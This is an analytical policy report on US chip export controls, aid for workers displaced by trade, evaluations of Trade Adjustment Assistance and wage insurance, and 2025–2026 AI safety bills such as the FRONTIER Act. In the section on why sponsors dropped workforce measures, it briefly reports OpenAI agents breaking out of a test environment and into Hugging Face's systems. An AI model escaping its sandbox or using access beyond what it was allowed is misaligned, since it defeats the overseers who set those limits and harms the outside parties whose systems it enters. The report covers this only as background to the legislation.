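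The GAIN AI Act came closer to a side payment than any other chip proposal, since it would have given American buyers first claim on scarce chips. Microsoft and Amazon, both large buyers, supported it. Chip workers would have gained nothing from it. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill. Senator Banks's office says the Act's main principles survived in the January 2026 rule on the H200, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

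Senators added three new chip bills to their version of the defence bill in July 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the versions negotiators had agreed on by early December.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months; let Congress block licences for other advanced chips within 30 days | Nvidia and AMD |
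| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Chip makers and their customers abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines | ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan |

Neither Faisal's account nor the summary of AI OVERWATCH from Banks's office lists any payment to workers or companies. Companies that opposed the bills sought changes to the text instead. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two companies lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions. Negotiators relaxed the MATCH Act so that a company such as ASML could ask permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. Weakening a rule can reduce opposition as effectively as paying the opponent, and it doesn't require an appropriation.

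The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the Senate, Democrats voted in July against opening debate because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Senate Democratic leaders have also pressed Trump to hold firm on chip controls (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*), so the chip provisions might make the final bill a little easier for them to accept.

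Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, endorsed the chip measures on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted Politico's view that the endorsement was significant. That day Scott also presided over a hearing at which senators questioned Huang about smuggled chips. Huang expressed support for a bill like the one Nvidia had fought, and Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing that one. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill before Trump could sign it.

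The provisions got this far because of a scandal, a security argument and a bill that Congress passes every year, without anyone having to offer a worker fund. They may not last, because the ban on the best chips could lapse around the middle of 2028. Supporters would then have to find another bill, much as TAA's supporters did every few years.

### Subsidies, and a payment in the other direction

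The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided chip makers with about $39 billion for building and equipping factories, along with a tax credit for the same purpose, but it did not compensate them for lost exports. It passed two months before the first major chip controls, and members of Congress did not have to accept those controls to pass the act. Companies that took the grants had to agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years.

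The subsidies also went mostly to companies other than Nvidia, which lost most from the controls. Intel, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Samsung and Micron received the largest awards because they make chips. Nvidia has no factories, so it received no factory grant. In August 2025 the government converted Intel's unpaid grants and another award into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company.

The CHIPS Act set aside $200 million for training. Builders of the factories it subsidises must pay the local prevailing wage, and companies seeking large grants had to plan for childcare. None of these provisions insures workers against losing their jobs. Intel announced in August 2024 that it would cut about 15,000 jobs, less than five months after the government announced a proposed award to the company.

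On licensed chip sales to China, the companies pay the government. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips in exchange for licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no rule to put this into effect. Trump raised the share to 25 per cent for the H200.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law bars the government from charging for licence applications. U.S. Wheat Associates praises the constitutional protection on behalf of wheat exporters in *Effects of 1980 Grain Embargo Echo Through the Years*. In January 2026 the administration got around both limits by putting a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Taiwanese factories make the H200, and chips bound for China can pass through the United States on the way, so the government collects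 its share as an import duty.

Nvidia pays the duty, though it may recover some of it by charging Chinese buyers more. The money goes to the Treasury's general fund, like other tariff revenue, and no law reserves any of it for workers. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China in a year, the Treasury would collect $2.5 billion, more than five times the yearly cap on TAA training money before 2021. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, so the Treasury now collects little, if anything.

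The revenue share and the farm clauses both make it expensive for the government to restrict exports. When sales stop, the Treasury has to make payments under the farm clauses and loses income from the revenue share. Reserving the share for displaced workers would give them and their unions a financial interest in selling more chips to China, and the fund would run out of money if a later Congress banned the sales. Sponsors of a chip control who wanted to pay for worker aid would do better to use money that does not depend on the exports they want to stop.

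### Why farmers get paid

The usual explanation is that farmers are organised and visible, while losses from chip controls fall on a few companies and their shareholders. The evidence partly supports this. Hundreds of thousands of farms across nearly every state received tariff payments, so nearly every senator represents some of them. No comparable group of American workers has visibly lost jobs to chip controls, and Nvidia's total sales have grown enormously since 2022.

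Like farmers, Nvidia is organised, and it has far more to spend on lobbying than most farm groups. It has used its influence to get restrictions lifted or weakened, which is worth more to it than a one-time payment. Farmers also preferred to get their customers back, which they did in 1981, but they received money while they waited.

The grain and chip markets also differ. When the Soviet Union could not buy American grain, the surplus lowered the price for every grower, including those who had never sold to an exporter. Demand for AI chips has generally exceeded supply, so Nvidia could sell other customers most of the chips China did not buy. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China.

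Satellites are a better test because the industry had no such queue of buyers. In the defence bill for 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites to the list of military exports, after a scandal over American companies sharing technical information with China. American manufacturers lost much of their share of the world market over the following years and blamed the controls, though other causes probably contributed. Congress gave the industry's workers no special aid. The controls lasted until another defence bill, for 2013, allowed the president to relax them. The case suggests that an export control can pass and last for more than a decade without compensation, even when it hurts an established industry with skilled workers.

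Farmers have another advantage over satellite and chip workers. The Agriculture Department already knows what each farm grows, and the Commodity Credit Corporation can borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury, so when a president's trade policy hurts farmers, the department can begin paying them within months without asking Congress for a new programme. It pays only people who own or share in the crop, not hired farmhands or the crews who move the grain. The Labor Department has no comparable fund for laid-off workers. Its emergency grants depend on yearly appropriations, and it had to stop certifying workers for TAA when the law expired.

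## Whether displaced workers received the money, and what it did for them

Farmers who lost sales in the trade war received most of their money within months. Displaced workers have fared worse, for reasons that vary by programme. Sometimes Congress never provides the money, sometimes most of the workers never collect it, and sometimes the help they get does them little good. Sponsors have to guard against each failure separately, because a guaranteed budget does not help workers who never hear of the programme, and a simple application form does not improve a bad training course.

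### Airline workers and the payments Congress never funded

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 promised up to six years of monthly payments to employees with at least four years' service who lost their jobs or took pay cuts. Federal regulators first had to find that deregulation was the major cause of the airline's bankruptcy or cutbacks. Petitions for trade adjustment assistance had failed a much similar test in the 1960s.

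That test never mattered in practice, because the act made the payments depend on later appropriations and, by most accounts, Congress never appropriated any money.

The act also required established airlines to hire these workers for vacancies in their occupation ahead of other outside applicants, which cost the Treasury nothing. Another provision let either house of Congress cancel the Labor Department's regulations for the programme without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Fourteen airlines then argued in court that the hiring preference was invalid too, because Congress would not have created the programme without a veto over it.

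In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the hiring preference without the legislative veto. When judges strike down one clause of a law, they keep the rest if it can still work as Congress intended, unless it is evident that Congress would not have enacted the rest alone. The preference left the Labor Department little to decide, so losing the veto hardly changed the preference. Congress had also paid little attention to the veto when debating the programme.

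The preference survived, but by then more than eight years had passed since the act, and the preference covered only people who lost their jobs in the first ten years. A court that struck down an AI rule would also ask whether Congress would have enacted a worker fund in the same bill without the rule. If sponsors had presented the fund purely as something given in exchange for the rule, opponents could cite that as evidence that Congress would not have.

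### Where TAA lost its applicants

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had money, but a claim could fail at several points, even in fiscal 2021 (October 2020 to September 2021), the program's last full year.

A claim began with a petition for a group of workers at one workplace, filed by two workers, their employer, their union or a state official. Workers and companies filed about three-quarters of petitions between 1974 and 2016, according to *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018). By 2021 state officials were filing about four in five, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program* (2022). During the pandemic the states moved many of those officials to unemployment claims, and petitions fell from 1,245 to 731 in a year. The department also suspected that some companies blamed the pandemic for layoffs that imports had caused. Nobody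 counts the workers who would have qualified but had no one to file for them.

An investigator in Washington then decided whether trade had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Investigators could subpoena a company's confidential records and had considerable discretion. In 2021 the median approval took 71 days and the median denial took 153, both longer than the 60-day legal limit. Officials approved 801 petitions and denied 217. Hyman found that petitions from companies succeeded about 22 percentage points more often than those from state career centres, perhaps because companies had better evidence or filed only when they had a strong case.

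An approved petition covered everyone who lost a job at that workplace from a year before the petition until two years after the decision. The state had to get the workers' names from the employer and write to each worker, who then had to apply at a local career centre to join the programme.

Many workers never responded to outreach. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program* for fiscal 2023 describes an Indiana mailing that sent flyers to 2,535 workers and cost $1,672. The post office returned more than 160 flyers, and three workers applied. Indiana then spent $1,500 on social media advertising for a layoff of 211 workers and received 27 applications. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap in application rates is large enough to suggest that the method of contact mattered.

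The same report describes an Oregon timber worker whose mill closed in June 2010. He took a minimum-wage job and did side work for several years before he visited a career centre and learned that he could still claim retraining because of the 2010 layoff. He finished a nursing course in June 2023. The department presents this as a success, and it eventually was, but he went years without help he qualified for.

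These are the numbers for fiscal 2021:

| Stage | Workers |
|---|---|
| Covered by petitions that officials decided | about 139,000 |
| Covered by approved petitions | about 107,500 |
| Took part in the programme in any way | 21,286 |
| In training | 10,937 |
| Received weekly income support | 5,460 |
| Received wage insurance | 2,410 |
| Received a moving allowance | 66 |

The rows cover different groups of people. Many of the 21,286 participants came from petitions that officials had approved in earlier years. The figure of 107,500 is an estimate made when the petitions were approved, so it includes people who later kept their jobs or quickly found others. A longer period gives a steadier comparison. From 2017 to 2021, officials approved petitions covering about 467,000 workers, and about 71,000 people, or roughly 15 per cent of that number, finished using the programme. Hyman reports that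 an evaluation of workers who had actually lost their jobs put take-up higher, at 25 to 45 per cent. Even at the top of that range, more than half of the workers who qualified did not use the programme.

Some workers had good reasons to skip training, which was the main benefit of trade adjustment assistance. The average course lasted more than a year. Half of the new participants in 2021 were over 51, and about half had no education beyond high school. The Congressional Research Service notes that a worker who wanted a new job at once might choose job-search help instead.

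Workers could collect income support only after their ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, and only while they were in training or had a waiver. The weekly payment equalled their last unemployment cheque, and the two benefits together could last up to 130 weeks. Under the 2015 rules, workers had to enrol in training within 26 weeks of the layoff or the approval. A worker who took a stopgap job and later lost it could easily miss the deadline.

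### The budget was not the main limit

The Labor Department sent states about $441 million for TAA in fiscal 2021, or roughly $20,700 per participant. Divided among all newly approved workers, that would have been about $4,100 each.

The states drew $58 million of the $208 million Congress appropriated for income support, and $12.9 million of the $20 million for wage insurance. Training money was tighter, because automatic budget cuts reduced it from $406.6 million to $370.5 million, and the yearly cap of $450 million had to cover related services as well. States excused 567 workers from the training requirement because no suitable course was available. That category includes cases where the money had run out, but the department does not say how many.

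A fixed cap does more harm when many people lose their jobs at once. After the 2008 recession, about 200,000 workers used the programme in each of 2010 and 2011, according to *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), yet yearly spending stayed below $1 billion. That is less than $5,000 per worker, about a quarter of the 2021 figure. Some of those workers probably wanted only advice, so the comparison overstates the shortfall. But a fund for workers displaced by AI could also run short if many were laid off at once, even if its budget seemed generous in a normal year.

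### After the programme closed

Workers laid off after TAA closed in July 2022 also got no benefits from it, even if officials had already approved their petitions. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) lists about 1,925 Electrolux workers in Tennessee, 1,400 Fiat Chrysler workers in Illinois and 1,300 Tenneco workers in Ohio who were certified but still employed on the last day.

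Congress appropriated $494.4 million for the programme for fiscal 2023, but the Department of Labor distributed only $89.7 million because so few people could still use it. The programme served 6,886 people that year. In the 15 months after the closure, states found 1,672 new participants, all of whom had lost their jobs before it, many of them years before.

People kept filing petitions, though nobody could investigate whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. By March 3, 2025 the department held 1,147 of these petitions, covering 192,296 workers by the petitioners' own count. They cover factory workers, but also 5,000 workers at CVS Health in Indiana, 3,933 at Tesla and 956 at Google in California. If Congress reopened the programme, officials approved petitions at the 2021 rate, and a quarter to nearly half of the workers applied, between 38,000 and 68,000 people would get help. The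 number would probably be lower, because many of the workers will have found other work or retired by now.

Newer figures are scarce. The Texas Workforce Commission's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* reports 396 new applicants in the state's 2024 fiscal year and about 77 people in training, while 46 petitions covering 4,949 Texas workers awaited a decision. The U.S. Department of Labor shut its online filing system in May 2025. It lists a fax number and an email address for petitions on its website, but states there that it may not accept new ones until further notice.

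When the programme closed, the labour secretary, Marty Walsh, estimated that this would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year (U.S. Department of Labor, *Statement by Secretary Walsh on termination of Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*, 2022). Officials had previously certified roughly that many each year, but far fewer had been using the programme, which may help to explain why its end caused so little protest.

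### How small the aid was beside the losses

The best evidence on scale comes from *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. It divides the United States into 722 local labour markets and compares those whose industries faced a surge of Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007 with those whose industries did not. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, it uses China's sales of the same goods to other rich countries. More exposed areas lost more manufacturing jobs, and their residents drew more government benefits of nearly every kind.

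For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, yearly government payments rose by about $58 per resident. TAA accounted for about 23 cents of that, compared with more than $8 for disability insurance and about $18 for medical benefits. TAA grew by a larger percentage than disability insurance, but only because it started from almost nothing.

Autor and co-authors later followed individual workers and found the same thing. As Hyman summarises it, workers hurt by imports turned to disability insurance more than to TAA. Disability insurance doesn't require a group petition or proof that trade caused the layoff. It also discourages people from working again and can last until retirement, so a government that fails to deliver temporary help may end up paying benefits for much longer.

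These figures measure how much money arrived, but not whether TAA helped the people who used it. An AI fund with a similar design could help its participants and still make almost no difference to the towns or occupations that lost the most jobs.

### Whether the training worked

The Labor Department's statistics don't show whether the programme helped workers. Of the participants counted in the fiscal 2023 figures, 76.7 per cent had a job about six months after leaving, and the typical participant's pay was 6.5 per cent higher than before. But the figures have no comparison group, and pay rose quickly across the economy in those years. In the 2021 figures, 69.0 per cent of participants who took no training had a job two quarters after leaving, compared with 67.7 per cent of those who earned a credential. This doesn't show that training was useless, because people who already had good prospects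 may have skipped it.

A fair test needs similar workers who did not get the aid. The usual way to find them is a lottery, but according to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, researchers could not hold one because certified workers were legally entitled to the benefits. Researchers have used three other methods instead:

| Study | People compared | Followed for | Result |
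|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica, 2012 | TAA participants and similar people on ordinary unemployment benefits | 4 years | Little or no gain; lower earnings |
| Hyman, 2018 | Workers whose petitions went to lenient or strict investigators | 10 years | About $50,000 more in total earnings, with the yearly gain fading to zero |
| Hyman and colleagues, 2024 | Workers just over and just under 50, the age limit for wage insurance | 4 years | About $18,000 more in total earnings |

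The research firm Mathematica evaluated TAA for the Labor Department. Peter Schochet and colleagues compared people who used TAA after losing their jobs in the mid-2000s with statistically matched unemployment claimants from similar backgrounds. They found that TAA had little effect on whether people were working or studying. A companion cost-benefit analysis estimated a net loss to society of about $54,000 per participant, largely because participants had spent so long out of work.

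The Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators mainly according to how busy each one was, and some investigators approved far more than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting aid for reasons unrelated to them. Hyman linked the petitions to Census Bureau records on about 300,000 workers and used this chance variation as a substitute for a lottery.

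Suppose one investigator approves 80 per cent of the other petitions they handle and a second approves 60 per cent. Hyman found that a 10-point increase in an investigator's approval rate raised a worker's own chance of approval by about 6 points, so workers assigned to the more lenient investigator would be about 12 points more likely to be approved. If those workers earned $1,200 more a year on average, approval would have raised earnings by $1,200 ÷ 0.12, or $10,000 a year. The method assumes that the choice of investigator affects workers only through the decision on their petition. Hyman checked this by showing that, within an industry, lenient and strict investigators received workers with similar histories.

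Hyman estimated that workers who used TAA gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but were about $50,000 ahead in total after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. The yearly advantage shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman thinks this happened because the new skills became outdated, and one of his reasons is that the gains faded only in states where training was short. In areas with high unemployment, workers who got the aid were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

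The gain for a worker is large, but by Hyman's figures, training cost about $10,000 a year for two years and extended unemployment benefits another $15,000 a year. Comparing the later earnings with these costs, he put the annual return at between 0 and 9.1 per cent, which he regarded as a lower bound.

### Why the evaluations disagree

The Mathematica researchers and Hyman differ most in how they chose the people to compare. Unemployed people who sign up for two years of training probably differ from those who don't. They may have fewer job offers, or know that their old trade is finished. Schochet and colleagues acknowledged that statistical matching can only adjust for what the records contain. If participants had worse prospects from the start, the comparison would make TAA look less effective than it was. In Hyman's study, workers' access to TAA depended on how readily the investigator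 handling their case approved petitions, so the two groups should have had similar prospects.

Timing also made the programme look worse in the earlier evaluation. The participants lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, while the economy was still healthy. Many of the comparison group went back to work while the participants were in class, and the participants then looked for jobs during the worst recession in decades. The evaluation followed them for only four years, so the results for a worker who trained for two or three of those years include nearly all the cost of training and very little of the benefit. Hyman's data covered two decades, with both good and bad job markets.

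His study also has weaknesses. Only 24 states and the District of Columbia let him use their records, and Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin did not. He could match about 13 per cent of the plants that had petitioned, mostly stand-alone factories in rural areas. He also left out workers who had earned more than $50,000 a year, so his results are a poor guide to how aid would affect programmers or lawyers. The investigator method measures the effect of aid only in borderline cases, which one investigator would approve and another would reject. Workers whom every investigator would approve might gain more or less.

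Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, which the Census Bureau reissued in 2022, deserves more weight on whether the aid raised workers' earnings, because its comparison depends less on guessing who would have done well anyway. Neither evaluation gives strong evidence that retraining repays its full cost to the public, and Hyman leaves open whether his findings apply to workers displaced by automation. The gains from retraining faded, and a short course might lose its value even sooner if AI keeps changing which skills employers want.

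### Wage insurance

In 2002, Congress added a wage supplement, a form of wage insurance, to TAA for workers aged 50 or over. It paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years. The total could not exceed $10,000 under most versions of the programme, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. A machinist who went from earning $50,000 a year to $36,000 would receive $7,000 in the first year and $3,000 in the second, when she would reach the $10,000 limit.

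Wage insurance gives people a reason to go back to work quickly, because they collect it only once they have a job. Extended unemployment benefits do the opposite unless officials attach conditions, such as TAA's training requirement. The risk of wage insurance is that workers take poor jobs too soon and get stuck in them.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive tested the effect of wage insurance by comparing workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. They used records for about 76,500 workers from roughly 1,000 firms that had petitioned for TAA. People a few months apart in age should be alike in most respects, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 would suggest that the insurance caused it.

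But disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted the change in employment at 50 among workers whose petitions had failed and who therefore had no wage insurance. For example, if employment fell by 4 percentage points at 50 in that group and rose by 5 among workers with approved petitions, the effect of wage insurance would be 9 points.

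Workers eligible for wage insurance were an estimated 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The difference then shrank, and it was gone after four years. Over those four years, they earned about $18,000 more in total, not counting the payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned an average of $68,630. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months earlier. There was no sign that eligible workers ended up in worse jobs, but wage insurance did not move them into growing industries, which some supporters had hoped it would do.

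Workers in the comparison group could still use TAA's training and income support, so the $18,000 is the effect of adding wage insurance to the rest of the programme. It is not directly comparable with Hyman's $50,000, which is the effect of the whole package compared with no TAA. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia workers, suggested that wage insurance and TAA training might have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. If so, wage insurance is better value, because it costs much less per person.

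Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government gained more than it spent. The average recipient claimed about $5,600, and many eligible workers claimed nothing. If one in three eligible workers claimed, the payments would cost about $1,900 per eligible worker. A tax rate of only 15 per cent on the extra $18,000 in earnings would bring in $2,700, and the government would also save on unemployment benefits.

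The result might not hold for a much larger programme. Very few job seekers had wage insurance, and employers did not know who they were. If millions of people displaced by AI had it, they would compete with one another for the same vacancies, and employers might offer lower wages because the government would cover part of the pay cut. The study also concerns people of about 50, who can easily end up retiring after a long spell out of work. Younger workers might respond less, or lose more by giving up training.

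Wage insurance also reached few workers. Before 2009 they had to find a new job within 26 weeks and give up the training benefits to qualify. A similar Canadian experiment required a full-time job within 26 weeks, and a German programme required people to apply before they started work. Take-up was low in both, and neither evaluation found a clear effect. After Congress dropped the American deadline in 2009, more workers joined, but only about 30,000 received payments over the next twelve years. In 2021 wage insurance accounted for about 3 per cent of the TAA money the Labor Department sent to the states.

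## AI safety bills and worker assistance in Congress, 2025 and 2026

Congress has not voted on any AI restriction that came with payments for displaced workers, and none of the main AI safety bills of 2025 and 2026 is known to include them. The closest was a June 2026 draft that would have had the Labor Department study an aid programme modelled on trade adjustment assistance (TAA). Its sponsors dropped the study from the bill they introduced seven weeks later. They were more willing to offer AI companies protection from state laws, and most of the bargaining over AI safety in Congress has been about that protection.

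### Broadband money and the ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 to 214. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and could have defeated it by voting no. She said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had.

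The Senate was using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets it pass a bill by simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is incidental to its policy aim, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed this test, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on broadband grants. A state that took the money would have to stop enforcing its AI rules. Congress had created the $42 billion grant programme in 2021, and states were already counting on it. Cruz said the condition covered only $500 million of new money, while Democrats said the wording put the whole programme at risk.

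The provision included money to satisfy the Byrd rule, but the money worked more as a threat than as a side payment. A state that wanted to regulate AI would have had to give up either its rules or the grants, which gave senators from rural states another reason to object. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the ban.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the ban with exemptions for artists and child safety, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once the ban was clearly going to lose, so the margin overstates the opposition. An attempt to attach a ban to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation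 Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump issued an order, which did not require a vote, telling the Commerce Department to withhold some of the broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome.

The Byrd rule would also make it hard to pass a worker fund and an AI safety rule together through reconciliation. Payments to workers are spending, so a simple majority could enact them. Duties on AI developers would probably count as incidental to the budget and need 60 votes. Sponsors who used reconciliation could pass the fund first and then have nothing left to offer in exchange for votes on the rule. This happened to health campaigners in 2004, when Congress passed the tobacco buyout without the tobacco regulation they wanted.

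### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft's first title covers frontier AI and its second covers workers.

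Title I applied mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It would have required them to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire licensed outside auditors, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident put lives in immediate danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Title I would also have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. This was a bundle in the sense used for trade bills, because the companies bearing the new duties would also have gotten relief from state rules.

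The part of Title II headed "Worker Protections and Adjustment Assistance" offered no assistance. Section 255 gave the Labor Department 12 months to study designs for a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program", drawing on the experience of TAA. The study had to cover who would qualify, what help they would get, what the programme would cost, how officials would collect evidence, and how it would fit with existing law. A separate report was to compare wider options, including changes to unemployment insurance and the tax code.

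Section 251 would have changed the law that requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, a requirement that Congress split from the 1988 trade bill after President Reagan's veto. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a layoff, the notice would have had to describe the AI, estimate what share of the job losses it caused, and list any efforts to retrain workers beforehand. Such notices would have given officials evidence that trade investigators often had to obtain from companies. But if an employer laid off 200 people and attributed 40 per cent of the losses to AI, nobody could tell from the notice which 80 people had lost their jobs because of it.

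The rest of the title paid for education and better statistics, including scholarships, up to eight AI centres at community colleges and career schools, new survey questions about AI at work, and yearly job forecasts for at least 15 occupations. These measures would help officials design an aid programme, and some would help students, but they would do little for somebody who had just lost a job.

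The study was worth very little as a side payment. If Congress had enacted the draft in January 2027, the override of state laws would have been in force for a year before the department finished the study. Congress would then have had to write, fund and pass a programme, with perhaps two years left before the override expired. The frontier rules would already have been law, so supporters of the aid would have had no vote on them to bargain with. TAA's supporters lost their leverage between trade bills in the same way.

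### Why the sponsors dropped the workforce measures

On July 23 the same six members introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, which kept the core of Title I and dropped the workforce title. The sponsors' remarks in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) do not explain the omission, so the reasons have to be inferred from the text and from that summer's events.

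Committee jurisdiction is the best-supported explanation. Trahan's office describes the bill as an update of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the June draft, in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. She and Obernolte sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House referred FRONTIER to that committee and to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The full draft would probably have gone to at least three more, because it also amended the layoff notice law (Education and Workforce), fraud statutes (Judiciary) and cybersecurity law (Homeland Security). Any of them could have delayed the bill, although committees often waive their claims to review one.

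The sponsors also removed the draft's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. Daniel Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, found this odd in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), since the bill sets up a channel for reporting incidents and employees would be the most likely to use it. Jurisdiction could explain this omission too, because protection against being fired is employment law, which usually involves the House Education and Workforce Committee.

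The sponsors were also in a hurry because OpenAI agents had just broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that "can actually pass this Congress". A narrow bill suited that aim, since the incident did not involve jobs.

Cost and opposition are weaker explanations. Title II was mostly studies, statistics and education grants, which are cheap compared with any payment programme. Employers had reason to dislike the layoff disclosures, but none of the critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) attacked the workforce measures. Parshall guessed that the sponsors had included the workforce, cybersecurity and research sections to gain support, and called those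 sections "horse-trading machinery". If he was right, the sponsors decided within seven weeks that the sections were not winning enough support to be worth the delay.

### How support changed

Most objections to the June draft concerned its override of state laws. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants issued a joint "hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the industry at workers' expense. A commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, warned instead that the audits could expose trade secrets.

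People who wanted strict safety rules were divided over the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it to be the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode too many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits but opposed the preemption. In remarks carried by ArcaMax, he argued that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

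The draft's workforce title did not win over these two union leaders, though union leaders are the people it would be expected to persuade. This is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to money, because the draft offered none. But their statement objected to the loss of state laws and the power of AI companies, not to the lack of aid. The draft would have kept state labour laws and state rules on how employers use AI, so the unions had less to lose from it than their statement suggested. They may have doubted that later bills would protect those laws and rules.

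Critics of the June draft responded much better to FRONTIER, whose override covered only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, and Trahan's office attributed the endorsement to the narrower override. Her office also collected praise from safety and policy groups in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but added that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Some groups were more reserved, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill still had serious problems.

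None of the supporters quoted in Trahan's release mentioned the missing workforce title, and none was a union. The bill gained supporters while losing its worker provisions, but its sponsors also narrowed preemption and gave the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend a dangerous model at the same time. Public Knowledge's change of position is the clearest evidence of how any single change affected support, because the group had named preemption as its main objection in June.

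Parshall pointed out that FRONTIER had no clause making its override of state laws depend on the federal duties it placed on developers. If a court struck down those duties and left the rest of the bill in force, companies would keep their protection from state laws and have no federal rules to follow. The Supreme Court made a similar separation in 1987, when it kept the airline workers' hiring preference even though another clause in the same programme was unconstitutional. Parshall thought that adding one sentence to FRONTIER would fix the problem.

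### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act moved slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Subramanyam wanted the committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, and to add language on containing AI systems. Speaker Mike Johnson then signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before its long election recess, according to Solender, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax.

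After the elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, Targeted News Service reported. The new version would let states keep stronger laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan is still talking to him.

| Bill | Main rule | Anything for displaced workers | Status in early December 2026 |
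|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Audits and incident reports; three-year override of state laws on AI development | Layoff disclosures, job forecasts, a study of aid | Discussion draft; sponsors introduced only the frontier part |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders; narrower override | Nothing | In the House, no floor vote |
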